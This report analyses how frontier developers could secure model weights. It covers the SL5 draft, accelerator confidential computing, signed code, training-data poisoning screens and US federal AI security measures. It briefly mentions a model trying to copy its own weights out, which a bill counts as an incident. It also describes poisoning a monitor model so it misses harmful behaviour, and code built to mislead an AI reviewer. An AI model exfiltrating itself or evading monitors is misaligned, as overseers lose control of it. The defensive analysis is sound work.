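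Someone could also steal the weights by carrying out one of the drives. A two-terabyte drive fits in a pocket, and the limit on the network wouldn't prevent this. Encryption protects a stolen drive if the thief can't get the key. The draft also calls for "appropriate physical safeguards" but doesn't describe them. Its rule on dual authorization should apply to loading weights onto a drive, since that is an operation on a covered model. The company would still need to track every drive, including damaged ones.

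Training at a single site avoids the problem, if the company can find one large enough.

### Protecting weights while a chip uses them

Encryption protects weights in storage and on a network, but the accelerator (the chip that runs the model) has to decrypt them to calculate with them.

Accelerators normally work under the control of a host, the ordinary computer in the same server, with its own processor and operating system. The host loads the model, starts the work and collects the results. In a conventional server, it can also read the accelerator's memory, so an intruder who takes over the host can copy the decrypted weights, however well the company encrypted them on disk.

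Confidential computing uses hardware to protect data during use, usually through a trusted execution environment, an isolated area of a processor whose memory the operating system and its administrators can't read. The draft extends this idea to accelerators, treating each one as a separate security domain that has to stay secure even when an attacker controls the host.

Most of the controls that the draft uses for this are already in CNSSI 1253 at high confidentiality and integrity. The government versions ask for much less:

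| Protection | Control | Government version | SL5 draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Device identity | IA-3 | NIST allows several kinds of identification, including network addresses | A cryptographic identity built into the accelerator |
| Key storage | SC-28(3) | CNSS selects it but names no safeguard | A hardware key store that the host can't read |
| Memory isolation | SC-49 | In no CNSS baseline | The accelerator blocks the host from sensitive memory |
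| Encrypted links | SC-8(1) | NIST's examples are network protocols | Encryption of the links between chips as well |
| Startup checks | SI-7(9) | All devices capable of checking their startup process | All accelerators, using hardware in the chip |
| Code signatures | SI-7(15) | Software whose vendor provides a way to check it | All code on accelerators in a Weight Enclave |
| Tamper protection | SR-9 | A tamper protection program, with no details | Protection for computing cores and any memory that holds decrypted data |

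The value CNSS set for the government's rule on startup checks applies only to "capable" hardware, so it doesn't cover an accelerator that can't verify its startup software. This makes sense for agencies with a lot of older equipment, which would otherwise have to replace it or record a failure, but it could exempt an AI developer's most important hardware. The rule on code signatures has a similar gap because it doesn't cover vendors that provide no way to check their software.

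### How a protected accelerator works

In the draft's design, the host still passes data to the accelerator but can't read it. The process has six main steps:

1. The accelerator starts up and checks its firmware, the built-in software that controls the chip, against keys the manufacturer placed in the hardware. It rejects firmware without a valid signature.
2. It records measurements of the software it has loaded and signs them with a secret key unique to that chip. This signed report is an attestation.
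3. The system that holds the encrypted weights checks the attestation. If the chip is genuine and has approved firmware, the system sends the weights.
4. The accelerator cuts off the host's access to the relevant memory, then decrypts the weights.
5. If several accelerators share the work, they check each other's identities and encrypt everything they exchange.
6. The accelerator encrypts the results before it lets the host read that memory again.

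The order matters in steps 4 and 6 because malware on the host could copy the weights if the accelerator decrypted them even briefly before cutting off the host.

Attestation prevents an attacker from swapping in a fake chip or an old firmware version that has a known flaw. But it only establishes which firmware a chip has loaded, so it will still be valid if the approved firmware has an undiscovered flaw.

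A large model doesn't fit on one accelerator, so the chips running it constantly exchange data over fast links such as Nvidia's NVLink. Someone who attached a device to one of these links could record that data, so the links need separate protection. Encryption has to keep up with the speed of the links, which requires dedicated hardware in the chip.

Tamper protection guards against attackers who open the chip itself. The draft requires it wherever confidential data is in decrypted form but lets the company choose the mechanism, suggesting as one option that the chip erase its secrets when it detects interference. Chip makers also have to prevent tampering during design and manufacturing, because a backdoor in the silicon could bypass every other protection on the list.

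### What current chips provide

Anthropic describes two ways to extend a trusted execution environment to an accelerator. The accelerator can support it natively, or a protected environment on the host's processor can serve as a bridge. In the draft, Anthropic wants native support so that a failure of the host doesn't expose the weights.

Nvidia's Blackwell chips fall short of this, according to Thiergart and colleagues. Blackwell has confidential computing features, but its memory isolation and code checks depend on a trusted execution environment in the host's processor. An attacker who breaks that environment may be able to reach data on the accelerator too. Commercial vendors also exclude physical attacks from the threats they promise to resist.

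This exclusion has become harder to accept. *Battering RAM* (De Meulemeester et al., 2025) broke the protected environments of Intel and AMD server processors with a device that cost about $50. *TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto et al., 2025) extracted secret keys from newer Intel and AMD systems with equipment that cost less than $1,000, and showed how an attacker could use those keys to undermine Nvidia's confidential computing.

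These attacks require physical access to the server, so guards and locked rooms still help. A company that rents servers in someone else's building is in a weaker position, because it often adopts confidential computing so that it doesn't have to trust the building's staff. The draft assumes state attackers, who could reach a server through an insider and could easily afford a $1,000 device.

Ascend-CC (Dhar et al., 2024), a research design, comes closer to what the draft calls for. The accelerator controls its own memory isolation, and the design doesn't rely on the host's processor for security. It shows that the approach is possible, but it is a research prototype that developers can't buy for their data centers.

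### Why chip lead times matter

The manufacturer has to include security hardware, such as a key store or a circuit that blocks the host from accessing memory, before "tapeout", when it sends the finished design to the factory. Software updates can often fix security problems, but they can't add this hardware later.

Thiergart and colleagues say that such features take years to develop, and that a customer who waits until a chip is on sale is too late to influence it. They want developers to approach manufacturers while the architecture can still be changed and to write the security features into purchase contracts.

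If a new accelerator feature takes three years to go from a customer's request to a working data center, a request made in early 2027 would be met in early 2030, after the draft's target of 2028/2029. The draft lists whether suitable accelerators will be available in time as an open question. This may be the hardest item on the schedule, since money can speed up construction more easily than chip design.

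Bargaining power is another difficulty. A manufacturer with more orders than it can fill has little reason to change a design for one customer, especially if the change takes up space that could be used to make the chip faster. Developers would have a better chance if several of them asked for the same features, and a shared standard could help them coordinate. A company that designs its own accelerators, as Google does, can set the requirements itself.

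The draft requires the buyer to test a sample of the delivered chips before accepting them. The tests check that the host can't read protected memory, that attestations are valid, and that the chip rejects unsigned firmware. They would catch a feature that doesn't work as advertised, but would be less likely to find a deliberate backdoor, which might stay inactive until it received a secret signal.

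### Signed code in Weight Enclaves

An attacker who can run a program on the system that holds the weights may not need to break any encryption, because the program can request the data from the accelerator. Two controls address this. CM-7(5) requires an organization to list its authorized software and block everything else, and SI-7(15) requires cryptographic checks on software the organization selects.

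CNSS requires CM-7(5), which allows only software on an approved list to run, at every rating for confidentiality and integrity. The list must be reviewed at least once a year. That can work in a government office, where people mostly use the same programs from one month to the next, but it is harder at an AI company, where researchers write new programs every day.

The draft deals with this by dividing the network. Inside a Weight Enclave, the company must test and sign every program before anyone can use it. The signature shows that someone with the signing key approved that exact version, and any change to the program makes it invalid. The draft also forbids interactive coding environments there, where a researcher types a command and immediately sees the result.

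On the parts of the SL5 Network outside the enclaves, researchers and AI models can run code that has not had full human review, but only in confined environments with limited privileges. The draft's main example is a covered model that writes research experiments. The model stays in the enclave, its code crosses the boundary as text, and the experiment runs outside.

This arrangement suits experiments on small models. It works less well for research that needs the weights themselves, such as mechanistic interpretability, which studies the calculations inside a model. A researcher who notices something odd would normally try a dozen quick variations, but in a Weight Enclave each one would need testing and a signature. An engineer whose training run fails at night would face a similar delay. The draft doesn't set a time limit for approval, so the burden depends heavily on how much of the testing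 a company can automate.

An experiment outside the enclave could also produce a model capable enough to need SL5 protection, for example if a new training method works better than expected. The model's weights would then already be in a less protected environment. A cautious company would estimate an experiment's likely result in advance and start the more promising ones in an enclave.

How strict the rule is also depends on what counts as code. NIST wrote SI-7(15) for software that an organization installs, and requires the check before installation. The draft requires accelerators to check code before running it, and its definition of code includes "operator binaries", the small programs that perform individual steps of a model's calculations, such as multiplying two tables of numbers.

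Even signed programs can leak data when run in combination. Suppose one approved operation copies part of the weights to a temporary area, and another returns the contents of that area to the host as output. Each is harmless in normal use, but a compromised host could run them in sequence to extract the model piece by piece. Thiergart and colleagues call this a composition attack and say that current systems have no mechanism to prevent it.

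Two possible defenses have been proposed. Firmware could allow operations only in an approved order, as Ascend-CC does, but the manufacturer would have to build this in. Alternatively, the developer could merge many small operations into larger "fused kernels" and verify that none of them leaks data, alone or in combination. This wouldn't require the manufacturer's help, but it would make the developer's software more complicated. It is not yet known whether either method is practical for training, fine-tuning and interpretability research.

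This system makes the signing key a valuable target. Anyone who stole it could approve malicious code for every enclave that trusts the key, much as the hackers who stole Microsoft's key could open mailboxes across its email service. The people and tools that review code are also targets. According to the draft, an attacker could write code designed to mislead an AI model that checks it for flaws.

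### Screening training data

AI developers bring large amounts of outside material into their systems, and some of it could contain poisoned text that plants a backdoor during training. Other attacks work on a finished model. A jailbreak causes a model to bypass its restrictions, and an adversarial example is an input with small changes that cause the model to make a mistake. The draft groups all of these as adversarial content.

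The main controls for this come from AC-4, Information Flow Enforcement. NIST wrote most of the AC-4 enhancements for equipment that passes data between networks of different classification. AC-4(15) requires an organization to examine these transfers for "unsanctioned information", and AC-4(9) requires people to review some of them. One purpose of the enhancements is to stop secrets from leaving a classified network, but the draft uses them mainly to stop harmful data from getting in.

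A company that followed the government baselines would not have AC-4(9) or AC-4(15). FedRAMP's older High baseline included AC-4 but neither of these enhancements, and the CNSS baselines also omit both. An overlay for classified networks might add them, but they would be used there to detect classified documents and malware, not text that could mislead a model.

In the draft, outside data goes through several stages:

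1. It arrives in a staging area that is physically separate from the company's internal systems.
2. Automated detectors examine it. They have to cover every format a model might read, including text, code, images, audio, video and configuration files.
3. Data that passes can move to the internal systems. Suspicious data, and data the detectors can't process, goes into quarantine.
4. People review the quarantined data, or a sample of it.
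5. The company records which version of the detector examined each item, so that it can scan the data again when detectors improve.

Companies choose how sensitive the detectors should be, with stricter settings for riskier material such as training data and code that runs the data center.

Thiergart and colleagues describe reliable detection as an open research problem and say that the best available defenses are insufficient against sophisticated attackers. A company could therefore follow every step in the draft and still train on poisoned data. The draft requires companies to invest in detection research, but that research may not succeed.

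Poisoned data is harder to recognize than ordinary malware. A security tool can compare a file with known viruses or run it in isolation to see what it does. A poisoned document may look like any other web page and have no effect until a model has trained on it and later encounters the trigger. A detector for poisoned data may also be an AI model, which an attacker can study and learn to fool.

False positives also make human review difficult. Suppose a company collects a billion documents, 1,000 of which are poisoned. Its detector catches 90% of the poisoned ones, missing 100, and wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest. The quarantine then holds 900 poisoned documents and about a million harmless ones. Reviewing the whole quarantine at a minute per document would keep eight people busy for a year.

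The company could discard all quarantined general training data, because losing 0.1% of a billion documents would probably do little harm. It couldn't discard items it needs, such as a particular piece of software, so its reviewers should check those first.

The draft is inconsistent about which data people must review. Its overview requires all external data to stay in the staging area until it has passed both automated detection and human review, but the detailed controls require human review only for data the detectors have flagged. Only the detailed version is practical for a billion documents, but under it people won't normally see poisoned data that the detectors miss.

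Rescanning old data could find some of that material, but by then the company may have trained several models on it. Deleting a document from the training set doesn't remove its effect on a finished model. The company would have to test those models for hidden behavior, try to remove it with further training, or start again from an earlier version.

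## Federal security requirements being written for AI systems

The SL5 draft comes from a private group, and no company has to follow it. Since 2025, federal agencies and Congress have been working on AI security requirements of their own. For a developer, the most important differences between these requirements are whose assets they protect, how strong an attacker they assume, and whether a private company has to comply.

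### NIST's overlays for AI

NIST is writing a series of SP 800-53 overlays under the name Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems (COSAiS). It published a concept paper on August 14, 2025. NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems*, the project's web page, lists five proposed use cases:

- adapting and using generative AI, such as an assistant built on a large language model
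- using and fine-tuning predictive AI
- using a single AI agent
- using several agents together
- security controls for AI developers

The page's odd title comes from an executive order that President Trump signed on September 29, 2026. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) describes the order as replacing the term "Artificial Intelligence" with "Super Intelligence". NIST renamed the project COSIS in October but left its earlier documents unchanged.

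Four of the five use cases are for organizations that use AI, often a model someone else built. In *Learn about the New NIST SP 800-53 Control Overlays*, Pillitteri and Vassilev (2025) explain that NIST picks a use case, assesses its risks, chooses and tailors controls for them, and then looks for gaps in what the organization already does. Their example controls for model poisoning include least privilege (AC-6), encryption of stored data (SC-28) and integrity checks (SI-7(1)). They expect the controls for AI to be largely the same as those for any other software.

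Their examples of risks from generative AI include poisoned data, malicious prompts and leaks of training data, but not theft of the model weights. That omission is reasonable for an office that rents a chatbot. Developers have more to gain from the overlay written for them, which NIST plans to release third of four.

Progress has been slow. NIST originally aimed to issue a public draft for one use case in early fiscal 2026, which began in October 2025. In January, it released an annotated outline for predictive AI instead. In that outline, NIST (2026) planned to release public drafts of an overview volume and the predictive AI overlay by the end of June, the close of the fiscal year's third quarter, and final versions of the whole series in 2027 if resources allowed. In late October, the outline was still the latest document on the project page.

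### A moderate starting point

The outline assumes an organization has rated its AI system moderate and already put NIST's moderate baseline in place. The overlay adds what is specific to AI.

NIST's moderate baseline has 287 controls, 83 fewer than its high baseline. Schellman estimates that Impact Level 6 requires nearly 600, before counting those in the Classified Information Overlay. An organization that followed the outline would have no separate control over physical access to its servers (PE-3(1)) and no immediate alert when logging fails (AU-5(2)), unless it added them itself.

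The assumption suits the outline's two examples, a system that predicts when machinery will break down and one that screens job applicants' résumés. A moderate rating would be hard to defend for the weights of a leading model.

NIST has said it will revisit the assumption and has asked for alternatives. A developer could also apply the overlay to a stronger baseline, since most of the overlay's advice doesn't depend on the moderate one. But NIST is choosing the extra controls with ordinary business systems in mind, so even with a higher baseline, the overlay would not protect against a foreign intelligence service.

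### What an entry adds

The outline has 11 worked entries and lists another 48 controls that NIST may include. Six of the 11 are not in the moderate baseline, so the overlay would add them. One of these is SC-7(10), the control on exfiltration:

| Part of the entry | Content |
|---|---|
| Requirement in the catalogue | Prevent exfiltration, and test the defenses at a frequency the organization sets |
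| Phases of the AI life cycle | Deployment and maintenance |
| Assumption | Exfiltration may do less damage during development and training, when ordinary IT methods may be able to prevent it |
| New guidance | Protect information that would help someone attack the model or extract private data from it |
| New advice on testing | Check whether an attacker can feed in data that makes the model reveal more |
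| Test frequency | Still open, but may depend on how sensitive the data is and how important the system is |

This entry is mainly about attackers who learn things by using the model. NIST's assumption about training is backwards for a frontier developer, whose training cluster holds the newest weights, possibly months before any customer sees the model. Unlike the SL5 draft under the same control number, the entry also doesn't limit how much data may leave.

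Some of the other entries would do more to protect weights. Under AC-6, NIST suggests giving each training pipeline and each service that runs a model its own identity, with access only to the datasets, model files and computing resources it needs. If the company set the permissions correctly, an intruder who took over one service could then read at most one model's weights.

None of the 11 entries changes the wording of a control, and only one, for vulnerability scanning (RA-5), fills in a parameter. NIST proposes scanning when a system is deployed, after significant changes to the model or its pipeline, and at intervals the organization chooses. The rest of the new text is discussion, which explains a control but does not add to what an assessor can require.

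The 48 further candidates include penetration testing, process isolation and the origin of components. They do not include AC-3(2) (Dual Authorization) or any personnel security controls. NIST says the list is incomplete, so later drafts could add both.

NIST does not require any organization to use the overlays, but an agency or customer could write them into a contract. A published list of AI-specific controls would make that easier.

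### What Congress has told the Defense Department to require

The strongest federal provision so far is Section 1513 of the National Defense Authorization Act for fiscal 2026, which became law on December 18, 2025. In *CMMC for AI Defense Policy Law Imposes AI Security Framework*, Matthew Ferraro, a lawyer at Crowell & Moring, calls it "an important first."

*FY2026 NDAA, Section 1513* (2025), archived in AGORA's public collection of AI laws, directs the Secretary of Defense to develop a framework of cybersecurity and physical security standards for AI systems that the department acquires. The framework must cover theft of AI systems, tampering by adversaries, counterfeit parts, poisoned data and insider threats. The text names only the department's own workforce as a source of insider threats, but the list is not exhaustive, so the framework could also cover staff at the companies that build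 the models.

The definition of a covered system is broad. It includes the components involved in developing and deploying the system:

- source code
- model weights
- details of the training methods and algorithms
- training data
- the software used to evaluate the system's trustworthiness

These are most of the assets a developer would want to protect, and the definition isn't limited to the copy of a model that serves the government. Unlike a cloud authorization, the framework could in principle cover the cluster that trained the model.

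The scope of the duty will depend partly on how "acquired" is interpreted. The department pays for access to models on GenAI.mil, and a developer might argue that buying a subscription is not acquiring the system. But the duty also applies to companies that host or deploy covered systems under an agreement with the department, which suggests that Congress had hosted services in mind.

### How strict the framework must be

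The framework required by Section 1513 must prioritize the most capable AI systems, which are likely to interest highly capable attackers the most. Its strictest requirements for contractors must provide protection "similar to the protection offered by national security systems". Section 1513 could therefore hold a defense contractor to requirements close to those of CNSSI 1253, even though it does not make a developer's own weights a national security system.

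The word "similar" gives the department wide discretion, and other parts of the section could weaken the requirements. The department must extend existing frameworks where feasible, including the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC). Defense contractors use CMMC to show that they protect the government's sensitive unclassified information, which is a less demanding goal than stopping a state from stealing a model. The department must also weigh the security benefits against the cost of slowing AI development, and tailor the rules narrowly to what each company does.

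Contractors have no new duty until the department amends its purchasing regulations or takes similar action. Section 1513 sets no deadline for that action or for the framework. It gave the department 180 days, until June 16, 2026, to update Congress on its progress. The framework must contain a timetable, budget and measures of success.

Section 1512 of the same act requires a security policy for AI used inside the department. GovWin IQ's *Which AI Provisions Made it into the Final FY 2026 NDAA?* gives a 180-day deadline for the policy, and AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1512* gives a date of August 31, 2026 for a follow-up report on threats and defenses. The policy is for the department's own staff and systems, though it may also affect developers that supply the department.

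Section 6601 deals more directly with stolen weights. The Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026) says it directs the head of the National Security Agency (NSA) to develop guidance on defending AI against theft or sabotage by nation-states. The NSA knows more about such attackers than any AI company does. The guidance wouldn't be binding, but developers could use it where RAND and the SL5 Task Force have had to rely on expert opinion.

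### The fiscal 2027 bill

The House Armed Services Committee released the final text of the fiscal year 2027 defense authorization bill on December 8, 2026 (Smith, *HASC Releases Final FY2027 NDAA*, 2026). Section 234 of the *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) contains a pilot program for automated "data security posture management" on AI systems. These tools search an organization's storage for sensitive data and show who can access it. They could find a forgotten copy of a model on a poorly protected server, but they would not stop anyone from taking it.

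Earlier versions and proposals covered AI security in more detail. The Senate Armed Services Committee wanted security standards for AI agents throughout the department and a strategy for building private data centers on military bases, where existing perimeters and guards could protect AI hardware. The committee's summary does not mention model weights.

One June amendment on file with the U.S. House of Representatives (2026) does call for strategies to protect the weights of advanced AI systems and the core insights needed to develop them. It also seeks an assessment of a centralized, highly secure government project to build advanced AI, including its physical security and its defenses against Chinese espionage. The weights in such a project would probably belong to a national security system from the start, which would largely remove the question of how to apply government rules to a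 private company.

### Standards for high-security data centers

In July 2025, the Trump administration issued America's AI Action Plan, which the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2025) describes as a policy agenda of nearly a hundred federal actions. One action is to create technical standards for high-security AI data centers. The plan gives the lead to the Defense Department, the intelligence agencies, the National Security Council and NIST, working with industry.

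The plan calls for data centers that run AI on the government's most sensitive information to withstand attacks by the most capable states. The SL5 draft is written against roughly the same attacker, which is stronger than the one NIST has in mind for its overlays. But the plan focuses on data centers where the military and intelligence agencies use models, so standards written for them might offer little guidance for a training cluster where hundreds of researchers need access.

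The plan does not bind private developers. They could adopt the standards voluntarily, but they may not be able to read the most useful parts if the defense and intelligence agencies classify them.

### The June 2026 executive order

Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), was signed on June 2, 2026, and deals with advanced AI and cybersecurity. It includes a general policy of protecting American intellectual property from theft by adversaries, but it does not mention model weights or require developers to secure them.

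The order gave the Committee on National Security Systems 30 days to prioritize the cyber defense of national security systems, but did not specify any changes to CNSSI 1253. It also directed several agencies to create a classified test of AI models' hacking abilities. The NSA's director uses the results to decide which models count as "covered frontier models". In the SL5 draft, the developer decides which of its models need protection.

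Developers may then choose to give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. The order makes this access subject to appropriate requirements on confidentiality, cybersecurity and insider risk, which would protect the model while officials examine it. If access ever includes the weights, the government's copy would become another target, and these requirements would be its main protection.

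This part of the order cannot be used to require a license for developing or releasing models. Congress can still set security requirements by law.

### Bills that would bind developers

Several proposals from 2026 would set federal security requirements for AI systems. The draft Great American AI Act would apply to developers with more than $500 million in revenue. According to the Office of Rep. Trahan, each would have to write, publish and comply with a safety framework that covers the cybersecurity of its model weights. Roll Call reports that developers could be fined up to $1 million a day for violating the bill's safety requirements, and that an outside organization, retained by the developer and licensed by the government, would conduct checks twice a year.

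This would make a company's promises enforceable, but the company would still write them. A developer that promised hardware limits on outgoing data could face a penalty for failing to install them, while one that promised only "industry-standard protections" would have made few specific commitments to break. The outside organization would also judge whether the framework is adequate, which should discourage the vaguest promises. American Action Forum's *Breaking Down the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act* notes that the draft also calls for studies of the security of model weights and data centers. These studies could later support more specific rules.

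The FRONTIER Act, proposed in July, goes further in this respect. A new under secretary of commerce would set minimum requirements for developers' frameworks through rules on a 180-day schedule. The bill would count unauthorized access to model weights as a "critical safety incident", even if nobody copies them (Office of Rep. Trahan, 2026). The under secretary would receive reports of these incidents, which could show how often attackers reach the weights. Outsiders now depend mostly on leaks and company announcements for this information.

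A third bill, the U.S. Senate's *Secure and Accountable Military AI Act of 2026* (2026), introduced by Senator Kirsten Gillibrand, covers only companies that supply frontier models to the Defense Department. Its unusually complete definition of a security incident includes theft of weights, credible evidence of attempted theft, foreign infiltration of staff, tampering with training data or saved versions of a model, and a model's attempt to copy its own weights out.

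### The measures compared

| Measure | Whose asset | Which attacker | Does it bind a private developer? |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIST's AI overlays (in progress) | The AI systems of any organization that adopts them | People who attack a model through its data, inputs or outputs; no level of skill set | No |
| Section 1513 (law) | AI the Defense Department acquires, including weights and methods | Highly capable cyber attackers | Only under a defense contract, after new purchasing rules |
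| Section 6601 (law) | AI that a state might steal or sabotage | Nation-states | No, it produces guidance |
| AI Action Plan's data-center standards (policy) | Government data and the AI that handles it | The most capable states | No, unless a contract requires them |
| Executive Order 14409 (in force) | Government systems, and developers' models during government access | Hackers and foreign adversaries in general | No |
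| Great American AI Act (draft) | Developers' own weights | Left to each developer's framework | Yes, above $500 million in revenue |
| FRONTIER Act (proposal) | Developers' own weights | Left to the framework and the federal minimum | Yes |
| Secure and Accountable Military AI Act (bill) | Models supplied to the Defense Department | Foreign adversaries, insiders and the model itself | Only under a defense contract |

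The measures that identify a state as the attacker apply only to developers with government contracts. The two proposals that would cover every large developer do not specify which attackers a developer must be able to stop. Under the laws and orders in this table that are already in force, a company that sells a powerful model only to the public has no duty to protect the model's weights. A competitor with a defense contract might eventually have to protect a similar model almost as if it were a national security system. If that is expensive, some developers may turn down defense contracts.

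## Should Impact Level 6 be the starting point for protecting model weights?

Thiergart and colleagues plan to build the complete SL5 standard on Impact Level 6. They explain why they chose NIST's catalogue but don't argue separately for Level 6. A case for it would need five premises:

1. The attackers who want model weights are the ones Impact Level 6 is meant to stop.
2. Controls written for classified information also work for model weights.
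3. A private company can meet the controls.
4. Meeting them would not slow research too much.
5. A company that meets them is less likely to lose its weights.

Some of these can be partly false without greatly weakening the case for starting from Impact Level 6, because a developer can add to its requirements. But even if all five are true, another starting point might be better.

### Are the attackers the same?

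Foreign intelligence services want Secret military information, and CNSS assumes that skilled attackers and insiders may already be in the systems its rules cover. An AI developer with a valuable model should probably assume the same about its own systems.

A state could sensibly spend more on stealing model weights than on breaking into any one Secret system, though. The Defense Department spreads its Secret information over many systems, so a spy who breaks into one gets a small part of the total, while a developer may have most of its value in a single file. The SL5 draft assumes an attacker with a budget of up to $1 billion.

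Top Secret is probably a better comparison for harm, because theft of a model that could automate AI research might well cause "exceptionally grave" damage. RAND's SL5 benchmark also calls for protection equivalent to that for Top Secret information. But a developer that started from Top Secret would use much the same list of controls, since CNSSI 1253 covers Top Secret systems too. The main changes would be stricter building rules and deeper background investigations, and the SL5 draft already takes its building rules from those for SCIFs. Top Secret systems can also fail, as they did in 2013 when Edward Snowden, a contractor at the National Security Agency, copied large numbers of documents from them.

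Nuclear weapons security is a useful model for guards, fences and two-person rules, but it is less useful for network security because weights, unlike warheads, can be copied over a network. A developer also needs its weights every day, while a warhead can stay in storage for years.

There is little public evidence about real attacks on model weights. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) found no confirmed, publicly documented theft of weights as of December 2025. The Meta and Mistral leaks that RAND counted involved copies the companies had already given to outsiders. The lack of public cases is only mildly reassuring, because a theft can go unnoticed.

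The first premise is therefore too strong. Level 6 is designed to defend against the right kind of attacker, but not against one who has made stealing a single company's model a top priority.

### Do the controls fit a file in constant use?

Locks and login checks work the same way whatever they protect. According to NIST's catalogue, organizations can also use the insider threat standards for classified systems effectively on other systems. These measures cover much of what a developer needs.

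The difficulty is that model weights are used differently from Secret documents. A Secret document may stay in storage until someone has a reason to open it, but a popular model runs day and night on many chips. The software that runs it has to read the whole weight file, and every answer sends data out of the system. Rules on who may open a document do little to protect weights in use. The government baselines don't address this problem, but developers can add their own rules, as the SL5 draft does.

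The government's rules are better suited to preventing theft than sabotage, according to *Implications of the AI security gap*, a 2025 essay giving the personal views of a researcher at Apollo Research, an AI safety organization. A developer can restrict outgoing traffic more tightly than incoming traffic, because most experiments produce small results but training needs large amounts of outside data. An attacker could plant a backdoor in the data used to train a monitor, a second model that watches the main one for bad behavior. The monitor might then miss the main model's attempts to cause harm.

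The researcher thinks a well-behaved model could be even more exposed to this kind of attack, because its developer would probably watch it less closely. The attacker would only have to change the model's behavior, which the researcher expects to be much easier than stealing the weights. The researcher still thinks states would usually prefer to steal a model. A developer that used Level 6 to protect against theft alone would remain fairly exposed to attacks that change the model's behavior.

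### What can a private company get?

A company can carry out most of the written controls without anyone's permission, including disabling accounts, keeping logs and locking its server rooms. Anthropic (2026) reports that it put its ASL-3 safeguards, the third level of its own scale, in place without waiting for its competitors. This is some evidence that a company can meet a demanding standard alone.

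The exceptions matter most when the attacker is a state. Companies get clearances, NSA-certified encryptors and government approval of a building through government contracts, which a company guarding only its own weights doesn't have. Belfield expects that, at the top of RAND's scale, companies may need help from intelligence agencies.

Thiergart and colleagues doubt that the private vetting in their draft is enough. Nevo suggests that two federal agencies, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and the Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency, develop screening for AI staff with sensitive access. This might require exceptions to employment law, for which he cites the Nuclear Regulatory Commission as a precedent. Private companies run most US nuclear power plants, and the commission requires them to screen their workers. A similar law for AI could give developers better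 background checks without a classified contract, but Congress would have to pass it.

The third premise is false as written. Without the government's approval, the cleared staff and the connection to the Secret network, most of what remains of Level 6 is a list of controls from FedRAMP High and CNSSI 1253. A developer could start from CNSSI 1253 with an H-H-L rating, add the few FedRAMP controls that deal with theft, and lose little that it could have obtained from Level 6.

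### How much would research slow down?

Holden Karnofsky, who led the 2026 rewriting of Anthropic's safety policy, gives his own views in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. He says that a company could protect its weights from state-backed programs within about two years only if it paused AI development or accepted restrictions with a similar effect. He doesn't think Anthropic should do either on its own, because competitors would carry on.

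According to the Apollo researcher, the delay would come partly from waiting for approval to run experiments or use new tools. Researchers could not take much data out of an experiment, in case it revealed the weights, and they would have fewer colleagues to discuss ideas with. They might also be unable to use the newest model to speed up their own work, a disadvantage that grows as models improve.

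The researcher expects safety research to slow down the most, because much of it tests how the strongest available model responds, which requires many people to have access. The researcher still considers the delay a small sacrifice for a company building something that could cause extreme harm.

An older talk, *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights*, estimates how long the research for SL5 would take. The available estimates cover rather different things:

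| Source | What the estimate covers | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Its ASL-3 safeguards, in use since May 2025 | "Reasonable costs" to the company |
| Karnofsky | Security against state-backed programs | A pause, "potentially for years," or similar restrictions |
| *Implications of the AI security gap* | Even a reduced version of SL5 | At least several years away, as of 2025 |
| *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights* | Reaching SL5 | Possibly five years of research, with massive investment |
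| Nevo | A national program to make SL5 possible | Two to three years, and tens of billions of dollars for secure data centers |
| Thiergart and colleagues | Switching to SL5 after years of preparation | Six months |

None of these is an estimate for Level 6, and the SL5 draft has no cost figure. Level 6 would presumably cost less than SL5, although the Level 6 citizenship rule could be very expensive for a company with many foreign researchers.

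A rough calculation shows why the size of the delay matters. Suppose a developer is L months ahead of a rival state, security costs it d months, and the state has a chance p of stealing the weights, which would wipe out the lead. The expected lead is

E = (1 − p) × (L − d).

Suppose a developer has a 12-month lead and, without extra security, a 50% chance of theft. It can expect to keep six months of that lead. If strict security cuts the chance of theft to 10% but slows research by 20% for two years, the developer loses 4.8 months to the slowdown. Its expected lead is then about 6.5 months, only about half a month more than without the extra security. If strict security slows research by only 5%, the expected lead is 9.7 months.

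These numbers are invented, and more than the developer's lead is at stake. Someone who has the weights can also strip out a model's safeguards with fairly little extra training, as *AI Security Priorities* (2026) points out. That risk could justify a delay even if the developer's lead shrank.

Nevo argues that most of the preparation doesn't slow anyone down. The government and the companies would develop the tools now and decide later whether to use them. Yonatan Cale makes a similar suggestion in *Things I'd suggest to an AI lab CISO*. A company could lay extra network cables before it needs them or, with its staff's consent, record which websites they use to find out what an isolated network would break. This argument is fairly convincing for buildings and cables but less so for habits, since researchers who have never worked under strict rules will probably lose a lot of time when the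 rules begin.

Developers may also have little time to prepare. Thiergart and colleagues note that OpenAI expects automated researchers by 2028, and that Anthropic's chief executive said in January 2026 that AI might be one or two years from building its successor on its own. If either is right, a developer could need SL5 before the draft's target of 2028/2029.

Redwood Research's *Access to powerful AI might make computer security radically easier* argues, more hopefully, that a company with a model worth stealing will also be able to use that model to protect it. But Rescorla (2026), in *What policy makers need to know about AI safety and security*, judges that AI currently favors attackers over defenders and may do so for some time. A developer might do better than the average defender because it has the newest model before anyone else, but canceling a building project on that basis would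 be risky.

High costs can also distort a company's judgment. Karnofsky says that under Anthropic's old policy he felt enormous pressure to conclude that models had not reached the capabilities that would trigger stricter rules, though he doesn't think the company made unreasonable decisions. The SL5 draft could create the same pressure, because each developer decides which of its models need protection.

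### Does meeting the controls prevent theft?

Some companies would benefit from following almost any serious standard. In a talk called *Security*, Lisa Thiergart said that developers sometimes still kept weights on researchers' laptops, though she expected this to become less common. RAND's benchmark for SL2 already forbids this, and Level 6 would also rule it out because it requires a closed network.

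Protection that can't stop the strongest states is still worth having. The Apollo researcher argues that it reduces the number of groups that can steal a model, and that a leading state would have its own reasons to keep a stolen copy from terrorists.

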